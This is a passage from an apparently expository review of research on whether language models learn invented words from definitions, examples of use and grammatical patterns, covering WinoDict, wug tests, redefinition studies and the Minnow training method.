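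Guessing gives 50%, so the raw percentages overstate how often the models use the definition. If a model uses the definition correctly on a share u of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is u + (1 − u)/2. By this rough measure, the largest PaLM used the definition on 57% of the Winograd items and 37% of the WinoGrande items, compared with 83% and 67% for people.

GPT-3 did worst without solved items in the prompt, scoring 60.3% on the Winograd sentences with invented words, which corresponds to using about one definition in five. It scored 88.3% on the same sentences with the original words. So a model the same size as the one that wrote the farduddle sentence could rarely use a definition to work out who "they" referred to. This makes the plausible sentences that GPT-3 wrote for OpenAI weaker evidence that it had learned the invented words.

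PaLM's score on the Winograd sentences rose from 65.9% with no solved items to 75.4% with one and 78.6% with five. None of the solved items contained the word being tested, so the gain presumably came from task recognition.

The human scores are less certain than the models'. Ten volunteers, who did not have to be native speakers, answered 15 questions each, giving only 150 answers across both sets. The human scores for the original words come from an earlier study with different participants. Still, people clearly also found the invented words harder, especially in WinoGrande.

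### Guessing from the form of a word

When PaLM received no information about the invented words, it scored 52.0% on the Winograd items and 51.9% on WinoGrande. This control shows that PaLM's success came from the definitions.

A model can still guess at an invented word's meaning from its spelling. In *GPT Perdetry Test*, Malkin, Lanka and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 invented words without definitions, each followed only by a part of speech and a dash, and GPT-3 continued with a dictionary entry. It defined "perdetry" as "an instance of inventing words, esp. as a hobby" and a "drobbler" as a person who enjoys listening to music. The researchers removed unsuitable definitions and lightly edited the remaining 146.

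People then saw two words and two definitions and chose which belonged together. With two invented nouns, they agreed with GPT-3's pairing 70.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 59.8% for verbs and 64.3% for adjectives. Word endings explain some of this agreement, since a word ending in "-ist" probably refers to a person. But people still tended to agree with GPT-3 when neither word had a revealing ending, so GPT-3 and the human judges seem to make some of the same associations between how an English word sounds and what it means.

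A plausible guess can still be quite wrong. In a second study, Malkin and colleagues used 20 words that a person had coined and defined. The coiner of "occhiolism" defined it as an awareness of how small one's own perspective is, while GPT-3 defined it as a belief that personal power increases with height. Judges preferred GPT-3's definitions to the coiner's in 40% of cases. Such a guess can pass a test that only checks whether a sentence sounds plausible.

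Real new words often contain more clues to their meaning than WinoDict's invented ones, because people build them from meaningful parts. In *KoAGE*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly defined, from the word alone, 25.8% of Korean words that had appeared after its training ended. WinoDict's letter sequences contain few such parts, and its sentence pairs cancel out most of the remaining clues.

### Synonyms, and where the definition goes

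Eisenschlos and colleagues also varied what PaLM was told and when. In some prompts they replaced the definition with a synonym, in a sentence of the form "The meaning of plest is similar to dread". In others they gave the new meaning to an existing English word instead of an invented one. These are the largest PaLM's scores on the Winograd sentences, again with five solved items:

| | Definition first | Definition after | Synonym first | Synonym after | Neither |
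|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented word | 72.2 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 88.4 | 52.0 |
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 66.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 | 83.3 | 51.1 |
| Original word | 85.5 | 93.8 | 87.2 | 91.6 | 95.6 |

PaLM's headline score of 78.6% comes from putting the sentence first and having the model score the definition after it. With the definition first, as in the farduddle prompt and most ordinary use, PaLM got 72.2%. On WinoGrande, the same change lowered its score from 68.5% to 62.7%. A perfectly consistent reasoner would do about equally well in both orders, because both contain the same information.

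Part of this loss comes from putting a definition before the sentence. PaLM's score fell from 95.6% to 85.5% when a needless definition of the original word came first. With invented and original words in the same layout, which is a fairer comparison, PaLM scored 13 points lower on invented words when the definition came before the sentence and 15 points lower when it came after.

Giving a synonym after the sentence raised the score for invented words to 88.4%. Eisenschlos and colleagues suggest this may be because the model then needs only a simple substitution. If so, PaLM could swap one word for another fairly well but had trouble getting a usable meaning from a 14-token definition. Consistent with this explanation, the longest quarter of the definitions were the hardest, with accuracy 12% lower in relative terms on the Winograd items and 5% lower on WinoGrande. Neither the number of tokens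 in the invented word nor its resemblance to the original word made a clear difference.

However, the advantage of synonyms almost disappears when they come first. A synonym then gave 74.1% and a definition 72.2%, and on WinoGrande the synonym was slightly worse, at 60.5% against 62.7%. If the model were substituting one word for the other, a synonym should help most when it comes first, because the model has already read that "plest" is like "dread". PaLM had an easier task with the synonym at the end. After a sentence in which councilmen refuse a permit because they plested violence, it only had to rate "dread" as a likely meaning, which is close to the original Winograd task with the key word moved to the end. The 88.4% is therefore weaker evidence of substitution than it looks.

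A more basic limit is that WinoDict cannot distinguish substitution from learning, because its definitions all describe existing English words. A model that worked back from the definition of "plest" to "fear" would get the item right, and so would a model that applied the definition directly. WinoDict can only tell either one apart from copying.

### Words with no English equivalent

To test whether PaLM was using a reverse dictionary, Eisenschlos and colleagues wrote 20 more items with meanings that English has no single word for. One meaning came from the Spanish "estrenar", to wear something for the first time. The model was told that the speaker can't wait to do this with her new dress, and had to decide whether she loves or hates it. Other meanings included the power of a work of art to move someone deeply, and hesitating while introducing someone because you have forgotten their name.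 The test replaced the foreign words with invented ones so that knowing Spanish, for example, wouldn't help the model.

PaLM scored 68.7% with no solved examples in the prompt, 73.0% with one and 76.0% with five, close to its results on the Winograd sentences. WinoDict concluded that models were probably not solving the test by working back from the definition to a known word.

The evidence for this is thin. With only 20 items, a score of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 51% to 91%. The researchers averaged five runs, but all five used the same items, so they don't narrow this range much. The researchers also don't report a control without definitions, which these items seem to need more than the others do. For example, someone who can't wait to do something with her new dress probably loves it, whatever the verb means, so a model might answer correctly without using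 the definition.

The items also don't rule out a rougher kind of substitution. A model that takes the invented verb to mean "wear" will still conclude that the speaker loves the dress, because that conclusion doesn't depend on whether the dress is being worn for the first time. English may have no exact equivalent of "estrenar", but "wear" is close enough to answer this question.

### Invented words and current models

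There appears to be no published score on WinoDict for any model from 2025 or 2026. Anyone who reruns it would also need to run the original sentences, to tell which errors came from the invented word. The original sentences were not trivial even for GPT-4. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists its score on the ordinary WinoGrande as 87.5%, against 94% for people.

The closest thing to a current result is in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026). Wu and Xiao made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, containing invented words, familiar words with new meanings, and familiar words with their usual meanings. Models answered four-option questions about a use of each word, first without its definition and then with a short one written from the source. The table gives the percentages of wrong answers on 456 questions.

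| | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words, no definition | 12.7 | 25.3 |
| Familiar words with new meanings, no definition | 36.5 | 44.2 |
| Familiar words with usual meanings, no definition | 4.2 | 14.8 |
| All questions, no definition | 18.2 | 28.5 |
| All questions, with the definition | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Wu and Xiao do not report errors on invented words separately for the tests in which the definition was given, but the totals set a lower bound on accuracy. GPT-6 Astra got about eight of the 456 questions wrong. Even if all eight concerned invented words, it answered about 95% of the 158 questions on such words correctly. The same calculation gives at least 92% for DeepSeek. Evidently, these models do not share PaLM's difficulty in using a definition at all, at least on questions of this type.

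The scores without definitions call for some caution, though. GPT-6 Astra was wrong on only 12.7% of the questions about words it could not have known, whereas guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time. The text around the word, the options or both must have contained strong clues. In WinoDict, accuracy in the corresponding control was close to chance, so a correct answer there is better evidence that a model used the definition.

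Wu and Xiao found one of the leaks themselves. A program that picked the option sharing the most words with the definition answered 68.6% of the questions correctly. With the definitions shuffled between words, it answered only 6.7% correctly. A model could therefore have answered many questions by matching words, without working out what the definition implied.

On the 143 questions where this shortcut did not lead to the answer, the definition still reduced DeepSeek's errors from 30.8% to 9.1%. In a larger set of 761 questions, Wu and Xiao also asked DeepSeek to write its own explanation of each word from its general knowledge of the field. Its accuracy was 69.9% with no explanation, 70.8% with its own explanations, and 96.6% with the real definitions. Its own explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Like GPT-3's entry for "occhiolism", they may have sounded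 reasonable, but they lacked the information the questions required.

Benchmarks of real new words use more natural language but make it harder to isolate the effect of a definition. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on recent Chinese coinages and found that they could often describe an expression correctly yet fail to produce the form it came from, giving a phrase with the same meaning instead. These models seem to have handled meaning better than form, which is the opposite of what copying would produce. On items that three leading models had all failed, adding a few examples to the prompt often helped, but some items remained unsolved even with three examples.

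### Giving a familiar word a new meaning

In WinoDict, PaLM did worse when the new definition was given to an existing word than when it was given to an invented one. It scored 75.6% with existing words and 78.6% with invented words. The difference was larger on WinoGrande, where it scored 60.4% and 68.5%. The old meaning interfered, but PaLM did not simply keep it, since its scores should then have been close to chance.

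For a time it seemed that larger models might be worse at using new definitions. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which bigger models did worse, includes one in which the prompt redefines a symbol or word and then asks a simple question. One item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. On this task, the smallest model in every family did better than chance, but in more than half of the families the largest did not. Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, found the same trend when they gave new values to physical constants and units. Larger models more often used the values they had memorised, and were more confident when wrong.

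The best current models no longer have this problem, at least on the older items. Wu and Xiao gave 1,244 of the redefinition items from 2023 to three models. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The items have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. But without the redefinition, both GPT models gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they had not just memorised the unusual answers.

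A model can also give the right answer while the old meaning still has some effect. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured this by adapting the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in blue. A prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The test compares the probability of "forest" with that of "hospital", then repeats the comparison with a word such as "class" in place of "doctor". "Class" suggests neither answer, so any difference between the two comparisons should come from the usual meaning of "doctor".

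In one small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, "forest" was about 19 million times as probable as "hospital" when the defined word was "class", but only about 3,000 times as probable when it was "doctor". A test that counted only correct answers would miss this difference, because the model would answer correctly in both cases. Wang found interference on average in all 11 models, all with at most 9 billion parameters. The interference was stronger when the old association was stronger, except where a word was redefined as its opposite. But "forest" is in the prompt, so a model could produce it by copying. The experiment is therefore good evidence that old meanings interfere, but little evidence about whether the model has learned the new one.

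A single added sentence can be enough to weaken a redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 870 pairs of words. For example, the prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ...". On average, such an instruction raised the probability of the redefined word (such as "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the normal word (such as "mouse") from 18% to 2%. But when a sentence like "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the sentence to be completed, the normal word again became the more probable of the two. The added sentence had almost no effect when the prompt contained no redefinition.

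The model was not obviously wrong to change its answer. The instruction gave "letter" a new meaning but didn't change the meaning of "mouse", so "mouse" is still a reasonable way to finish after a sentence about a mouse eating crumbs. If an invented word's definition has no one-word equivalent, a sentence like "The mouse eats crumbs" can't supply a competing answer in quite the same way.

Models still have trouble with redefinition in formal reasoning, where a small change of meaning can change the answer. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, gave 30 logic and circuit problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. In logic, AB normally means "A and B", and A + B means "A or B". One problem redefined AB as A + B and asked the models to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the usual rules, the answer is B. Under the new definition,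 the expression becomes "A or B, or not A or B", which is always true. Claude applied the new definition, while the other two models answered B.

The models switched roles on another item, which described a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. This is really an AND gate. ChatGPT accepted the description, but Claude rejected it and used the standard NAND. Only about seven of the 30 problems tested redefinition, and each model got five or six of them right, so we can't use the results to rank the models. But they show that capable models still sometimes revert to a familiar meaning.

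*Not What You Meant* (2026) used a more careful design to study the word "not", which has several exact definitions in logic programming. On problems where four of these definitions give the same answer, Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 78% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 81%. Both did much worse on problems where the definitions give different answers, although these problems were not longer. The models had apparently used their default meaning of "not" in both kinds of problem, which could be detected only where the definitions give different answers.

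### Questions that need the whole definition

WinoDict has no questions like the one about the ladder that Ana vemped to Carl, where the nearest familiar word leads to the wrong answer. Contracts provide some, because lawyers often give an ordinary term a narrower meaning.

One of the contracts that Wu and Xiao used restricts "Trademarks" to the names in an attached list, Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Wu and Xiao asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. Under the definition the answer is no, though anyone who reads "Trademarks" in the ordinary way will probably say yes. GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong without the definition and right with it, so here it used the restriction as well as the general idea of a trademark.

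The model did not use the definitions reliably. Over 1,500 contract questions, they raised its accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%. With the definitions, the model corrected 163 wrong answers, but it left 157 uncorrected and changed 83 right answers to wrong ones. It is hard to say how many of these failures were the model's fault, because some definitions refer to other parts of a contract that the model did not have, and models had written most of the questions and answers. One of the researchers checked nine contract questions, chosen mainly because two other models had disagreed about them, and found that six were faulty or lacked enough evidence for an answer. On a separate set of 671 questions built more closely around the definitions, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% when the model had the original wording.

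These results suggest that a good current model can use the restrictive parts of a definition when the question is sound. But the words tested were familiar ones, and "Trademarks" in the contract still means a kind of trademark. No one seems to have published a test of a current model that uses such questions about invented words and has a no-definition control as strict as WinoDict's. Such a test could start from Wu and Xiao's restaurant and trading vocabularies, with words like "vemp" added.

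## Tests of grammar: inflecting a new word and fitting it into sentences

GPT-3's prompt contained "farduddle" and "screeg" but not "farduddles" or "screeghed", so GPT-3 could not have copied the inflected forms from it.

The plural is weaker evidence against copying than the past tense, because the prompt already contained "whatpus" in a very similar phrase. No invented verb came before "screeg", so GPT-3 had to form the past tense from what it had learned about English. It also added a stray h, which exact copying would not have produced.

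As with Berko's "wugs", neither form shows that GPT-3 used the word's meaning. To inflect each word, GPT-3 needed only its part of speech, which it could get from phrases like "to do a" and "to screeg something" without using the rest of the definition. Swapping the definitions of "farduddle" and "screeg" would change the forms, but only because one defines a noun and the other a verb.

### Words that GPT-2 coined

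A form that is missing from the prompt may still come from the training text, and few researchers can check this. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues were able to check in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023) because they had GPT-2's training text, about 7.7 billion words from web pages. For each of the 92 basic irregular verbs in English, they found the mistaken regular form in that text, such as "becomed" or "teached". They warn testers not to assume that nonsense words like "wug" are absent either.

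In one experiment, the largest GPT-2 continued the openings of 1,000 web pages for 1,100 tokens each. A word counted as new only if it appeared neither in the training text nor earlier in the same passage, including the prompt. By this rule, repeating an invented word from the prompt is copying, but adding an ending that the prompt didn't show produces a new word.

GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness", "Swissified" and "Brazilianisms". Researchers judged by hand both its new words and those in the human-written continuations of the same pages.

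| | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 96 | 99 |
| Fits the grammar of the sentence | 94 | 97 |
| Meaning clearly suits the context | 20.9 | 32.7 |
| Meaning clearly or probably doesn't suit the context | 11.6 | 0.3 |

GPT-2 chose correctly between -s and -es in 72 of 74 new plurals (the exceptions were "SQLes" and "1099es"). It also made the verb agree with a new plural noun in 25 of 26 cases, even when several singular nouns stood in between. It did much worse with acronyms, as only 28% of its new ones matched the phrase they stood for, compared with 81% of those that people wrote.

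People scored only 32.7% for clearly suitable meanings, so GPT-2's low figure is less of a failure than it looks. Most contexts don't show exactly what a word has to mean. The last row is more informative. In one passage, GPT-2 described an optional "no-knockout" version in which "you can actually be knocked out". The word is well formed, but the sentence contradicts its meaning. GPT-2's good grammar was therefore a poor guide to whether its new words made sense.

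Most of these words combine parts that GPT-2 had seen in training, unlike "farduddles", whose stem was new. A few are closer to it, such as the plural in "using the LHAW to take out other LHAWs", which GPT-2 wrote although "LHAW" appeared only in the passage and never in training. McCoy and colleagues think GPT-2 added the ending directly to the stem, because it had no similar word on which to model the plural. That seems likely, though other acronyms in capitals might have been similar enough. Elsewhere GPT-2 seems to have worked by analogy. From "torero", a bullfighter, it produced "tearingros" and "tearsros", replacing "tore" with other forms of the verb "tear".

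### Plurals and past tenses in several languages

GPT-2's score depends partly on which words it coined, but in a wug test the tester chooses the invented words. In *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023), Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues gave the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT wug tests in four languages. In English, ChatGPT had to supply the past tense of 50 invented verbs. In German it had to form plurals, in Tamil past tenses, and in Turkish various forms of nouns and verbs.

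People often disagree about such words, so an answer counted as correct if it was among the five most common human answers. Turkish allows only one correct form. The table gives ChatGPT's best percentage across several styles of prompt. The human figure is how often one person's answer was among the other people's most common answers.

| | ChatGPT | People | Best specialised program |
|---|---|---|---|
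| English | 82.8 | 87.6 | 100 |
| German | 88.9 | 87.9 | 94.3 |
| Tamil | 43.4 | 43.9 | 63.3 |
| Turkish | 59.0 | – | 68.0 |

The Tamil and Turkish results rest on human answers from only five people and one person, respectively. ChatGPT got no Tamil verbs right without examples in the prompt, so its correct Tamil answers depended on those examples. In English, a very simple program that learns endings from a list of real verbs got everything right, so passing an English wug test evidently takes little more than learning endings this way.

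ChatGPT sometimes gave the past tense of a real verb that looked like the invented one: "blushed" for "blus", "fried" for "fride" and "did" for "dedo". These substitutions were based on spelling instead of meaning. Weissweiler and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT produced whatever word best fitted the prompt instead of adding an ending to a stem. The English items made this mistake more likely, because the researchers had created them by changing one or two letters in real irregular verbs.

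In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of invented words. There were 30 words each in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The models were tested in all four languages and each person in one. Some of the English speakers replaced an invented word with a real one, writing "computers" or something similar for "fomputer", and others made typing errors. The models avoided such slips, except for BERT, an older kind of model that failed almost completely. With BERT excluded, people and models did not differ significantly overall, but the models did better in English, where Mistral scored 100% and people averaged 84.8%.

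This test was easier than it sounds. The prompt showed that the plural of "glorp" is "glorps", and each invented word was a real word with its first consonant changed, such as "rospital" or "mucumber". A model could therefore base the plural of "rospital" on "hospitals". People who reasoned sensibly from "fungi" also lost marks, because "sungi" was counted as a wrong plural of "sungus".

Models were least accurate in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four languages. Pantelidou and colleagues found that the number of speakers, which they used as a stand-in for the amount of training text, predicted accuracy better than grammatical complexity did. This result is only suggestive because it comes from four languages, but it fits the Tamil results and would make sense if models get word endings from training and not from the prompt.

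### Choosing "a" or "an" before a new word

A new word can also affect the form of the words around it. English speakers say "a whatpu" but "an occhiolism" because the article depends on the first sound of the next word. A model has to choose the article before it writes the noun, and without access to the sound of either word. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) worked out how three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters make this choice.

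A model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. Kim and Lee looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that separates tokens beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. They found the weights using words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", then tested them on exceptions like "hour" and "university", where a rule based on the first letter always gives the wrong article. The sum sorted all 41 exceptions correctly in one model, 39 of 41 in another and 49 of 50 in the third, so it follows sound more than spelling.

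For their version of the wug test, they built 500 artificial embeddings that resembled those of real words and changed only this one sum. The model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." with the artificial token as the noun. As the sum moved from a value typical of "banana" to one typical of "apple", the model's preference shifted from "a" towards "an". The model can't have memorised an article for a token that never occurred in training, so it must have learned something more general.

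The models can choose the right article before producing the noun because they have already predicted the noun. Kim and Lee used the numbers in a late layer, just before the article, to make five guesses at the coming noun, and the guesses included it about 90% of the time. When they changed the part of this prediction that concerns the noun's first sound, the model switched articles in up to 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Changing the corresponding sum for artificial tokens had similar effects on word forms in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French.

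But when Kim and Lee asked the models directly whether an artificial noun began with a vowel sound, changing the sum affected the answers only weakly and inconsistently. A model can follow a pattern without being able to report it, so asking a model about an invented word may lead us to underestimate what it can do with the word.

These artificial tokens are not quite invented words, because a word like "farduddle" begins with a familiar token such as "far", and the model already has the information to put "a" before that token. The experiment is good evidence of a general pattern in the model, but the model can apply that pattern without learning anything about the new word.

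### When a new combination sounds right

English speakers readily understand "she drank the bottle" to mean that she drank its contents. The verb forces this reading, which linguists call coercion. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* tests whether models interpret invented nouns this way. In one item, Jim rinses a glempkit, places it on the stove, corks it and lifts it by the rim. The next sentence is "Then he sipped the glempkit." The alternative tells a similar story about a substance called tropmir and ends with Jim chipping it.

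Two native speakers preferred the sentence with the container in 94% of the 60 pairs. Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters, preferred it in 85% and GPT-5.4 in 75%. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 49% to 65%. The Qwen3 and GPT-5.4 figures are not strictly comparable, because GPT-5.4 picked an answer, while Qwen3's preference was based on the probabilities it gave to the sentences.

This preference, unlike a plural, can depend on meaning, since the model has to infer from the earlier sentences that a glempkit holds things. Running the test without those sentences would show how much of the preference comes from "sipped" and "chipped" alone.

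Speakers also avoid some combinations that would make sense, such as "the asleep cat". One explanation, called preemption, is that people keep hearing "the cat that was asleep" where the shorter phrase would have worked, and conclude that the shorter one isn't used. They extend this avoidance to new words. In a 2011 experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, people were less willing to put an invented adjective before its noun if the adjective resembled "asleep".

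The 2026 study tried this on models with adjectives like "asneld", which resembles "asleep", and "blelming", which doesn't. The table shows the percentage of times the adjective came before the noun, alongside Boyd and Goldberg's results for people.

| | "Asleep" type, familiar | Other, familiar | "Asleep" type, invented | Other, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
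| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |

GPT-5.4 avoided phrases like "the asleep cat" about as much as people do, but it showed no such avoidance with invented words. The small difference in the opposite direction could easily be chance, since there were only 40 items. When asked directly, the models could tell the two kinds of invented adjective apart almost every time, but they did not follow the pattern. This is the reverse of what happened with "a" and "an".

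The comparison with people is loose, since people made up their own sentences while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek chose between two. It also seems harsh to call "the asneld cat" a mistake when people put such adjectives before the noun 62% of the time. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the result is consistent with another experiment that the study cites, by Wang and colleagues (2026, not the Wang who adapted the Stroop task). They removed from the training text the phrasings that should teach a model to avoid a certain error with verbs. If models learned by preemption, the error should have become more likely, but it became less likely.

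In a third test in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, the grammar of a new verb depends on the meaning given in the prompt. Four sentences show that "to blesp" is something like selling, or that "to brulm" is something like hauling. "Sold her sister the document" is normal English, but "hauled her sister the document" sounds odd, so a model that has understood the sentences should accept "blesped her sister the document" more readily than "brulmed her sister the document". GPT-5.4 chose this word order for 32.5% of the selling verbs and 20% of the hauling verbs. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, showed a larger difference, 35% against 12.5%, and DeepSeek showed none. GPT-5.4's difference is too small to rely on, but a larger test of this kind could provide evidence about whether models learn a new word's meaning, which a test of plurals can't.

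### Beating people without generalising like them

A model can score highly and still generalise in a different way. Some Spanish verbs, such as "poner" (to put), have an odd pattern. The stem "pong-" appears in "pongo" (I put) and in every form of the present subjunctive, which is used for wishes and doubts, among other things. The other ordinary present-tense forms use "pon-", as in "pones" (you put). Nothing in the meaning or sound of these forms explains why "pongo" shares a stem with the subjunctive.

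In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained small transformers on Spanish verb forms to see whether the models would extend this pattern. Each model received two forms of a verb, letter by letter, and had to produce a third. Unlike a language model, it could not read a definition. The researchers compared the models with 107 Spanish speakers who had done the same task with 15 invented verbs in 2015.

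When the share of training verbs that followed the pattern was about as low as in real Spanish, the transformers produced the expected stem in 43% to 49% of cases, while people averaged 33%. People did best on the "I" form, with 37%, and scored 27% to 29% on the subjunctive. But three of the five kinds of transformer scored 79% to 88% on the subjunctive and almost 0% on the "I" form. The other two did equally well on both, as if the pattern did not exist.

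The transformers scored higher than people on average but didn't generalise as people do. A higher score may not even be better, because a speaker who doesn't extend an irregular pattern to a new verb has made no mistake in Spanish. The invented verbs also switched between consonants, such as "bus-" and "but-", in ways that no Spanish verb does. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge that the transformers may have failed because of these strange consonants rather than the pattern.

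### Old patterns and new words

The model learned in training that English plurals end in s, and it only attaches the s to a new string, so a sceptic can object that none of this is learning from the prompt. But the children who told Berko about two "wugs" had also learned the plural long before they saw a wug. If their answers show that they had a general rule, the same performance is evidence of generalisation in a model.

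Even so, inflecting a word doesn't test whether it has been learned, since neither the child nor the model needs to know what a wug is. People and models may also generalise in different ways. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns. Adjectives ending in "-ish", such as "friquish", take "-ness", but those like "cormasive" can take either "-ity" or "-ness". The researchers checked that neither the adjectives nor the resulting nouns occurred in GPT-J's training text, then compared the model's choices with those of two kinds of program, one that applies rules and one that looks for similar words.

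For "pepulative", the rules predicted "-ity", but GPT-J preferred "-ness", probably because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. Across the "-ous" adjectives, the best program based on similar words matched 70% of GPT-J's choices, and the best rule-based program matched 66%. The gap is modest, and neither program predicts GPT-J especially well. But Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J was sensitive to how often individual words occurred, whereas people pay more attention to how many different words follow a pattern.

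People and models differ more when a new word has no plausible meaning. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught both the verb "blorked" in active sentences only. In the first experiment, white things always blorked red things, which fits no English verb. People could work out which nouns belonged where in "The ... has always been blorked by the ...", and showed no reliable drop in accuracy from active to passive. The models did worse on the passive, both in this experiment and in one where buildings blorked vehicles, which fits verbs such as "house" or "shelter". The models succeeded only when the nouns suggested a common verb, in sentences where people blorked drinks.

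Wilson and Frank trained these models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters, on the new verb instead of explaining it in a prompt. The result may not hold for a large model given a definition. If it does, substitution matters for grammar as well as meaning. The definition of "screeg" gives a model a familiar verb phrase, "swing a sword", whose grammar it can reuse. A new verb with no familiar counterpart would be a harder test, even if the model only had to put it in the passive.

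## Learning a word from examples of its use

Someone who reads "The farduddles made the floor shake" and "After forty farduddles she had to sit down" has no definition to substitute for the word and must infer what a farduddle is. Both sentences could describe either a jump or a heavy dance step. The children in Carey and Bartlett's study had to infer the meaning of "chromium" in this way, but OpenAI never tested GPT-3 like this.

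The model can still substitute a familiar word for the invented one, but it has to work out which word from the examples, as Miller and Gildea's schoolchildren did with "usurp". Examples of use are therefore a much harder test when no familiar word fits all the sentences.

### Practising on thousands of words

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, tried to train the general skill of learning a word from examples of its use. Their method, Minnow, selects thousands of the less common words in ordinary text and collects sentences that contain each one. For "ski", two of the sentences might be "Susie learned to ski last winter" and "People ski on tall mountains".

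Minnow then replaces "ski" in every sentence with a placeholder, a special token with no meaning of its own, and joins five such sentences into one text. The model learns to predict this text token by token in the usual way. When the placeholder first appears, the model has no earlier uses to draw on. By the fifth sentence it has four, and using them improves its predictions.

The same placeholder stands for "ski" in one text and for another word in the next, so the model can't store a lasting meaning for it. To predict well, the model has to infer the placeholder's meaning from the surrounding sentences each time.

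Wang and colleagues used Minnow to train small models from scratch, with about 87 and 103 million parameters, on either speech addressed to children or a mixture of texts. These collections contained 5.8 and 7.8 million tokens. For comparison, a child hears roughly 3 to 12 million words a year. They also applied Minnow to Llama 3, an existing 8-billion-parameter model, adjusting only the weights that represent the placeholder and the mark between sentences. Such a small change can hardly have given Llama a new ability. More likely, it gave the model a clearer signal that there was a word to work out.

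For comparison, Llama without this training read the same sentences with "dax" in place of the missing word. This was a handicap because "Susie goes skiing in the winter" became "Susie goes dax in the winter", without the "-ing" that English requires there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "dax" may have made the untrained model look worse than it is.

### Telling hidden words apart

One test gave a model four groups of four sentences, each group with a different hidden word. The model had to choose which group another sentence belonged to. None of the hidden words were practice words. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

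| | Speech to children | Mixed texts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |
| Llama 3, word deleted | 58.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3, "dax" | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| Small model trained with Minnow | 72.3 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 trained with Minnow | 79.1 | 86.5 |

The small models did about as well as Llama with "dax", although Llama had read vastly more text. But Llama also did well when Wang and colleagues deleted the hidden word, which left nothing to learn. It could probably match sentences by topic, such as snow, whatever word was missing. On the mixed texts, Llama scored only eight points higher with "dax" than with the word deleted. The small models may have relied on topics too, but the researchers did not report the deletion control that would help check this.

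A second test removed this clue. The model saw one sentence for each of two hidden words, such as "A ... needs two people" and "She ... at the group". It then had to decide which word fitted an unrelated sentence, such as "The colonel ... us to a hotel." The answer depends only on the part of speech, and guessing would score 50%. Llama with "dax" scored 64%, and Minnow raised this to 83%. The small model trained on mixed texts scored 77%.

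When choosing between a noun and a verb, untrained Llama tended to choose the verb. It got 99% of the sentences that needed a verb right, but only 43% of those that needed a noun. With Minnow, the figure for nouns rose to 75%. This is good evidence that a model can learn a word's part of speech from a single sentence, but like the plural "wugs", it doesn't show that the model has learned what the word means.

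### Writing new sentences and definitions

Wang and colleagues also had Llama write a fifth sentence after reading four. GPT-4o compared each sentence from the Minnow-trained model with one from the model without that training, and could declare a tie. On the mixed texts, it chose the Minnow-trained model's sentence in 52% of cases and the other model's in 32%. With a version of Llama that could follow instructions, the margin was smaller, 47% to 41%.

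Some of Minnow's sentences were very good. The hidden word in one group was "vestigial", and the four sentences in the prompt mentioned blind animals, a reflex and the wings of flightless beetles. Minnow's continuation listed the vestigial structures of the human body, including the appendix, the coccyx and the wisdom teeth. None of these was in the prompt, so the model must have recognised the idea and drawn on what it already knew. The inference is impressive, but it is closer to filling in a blank than to learning a word.

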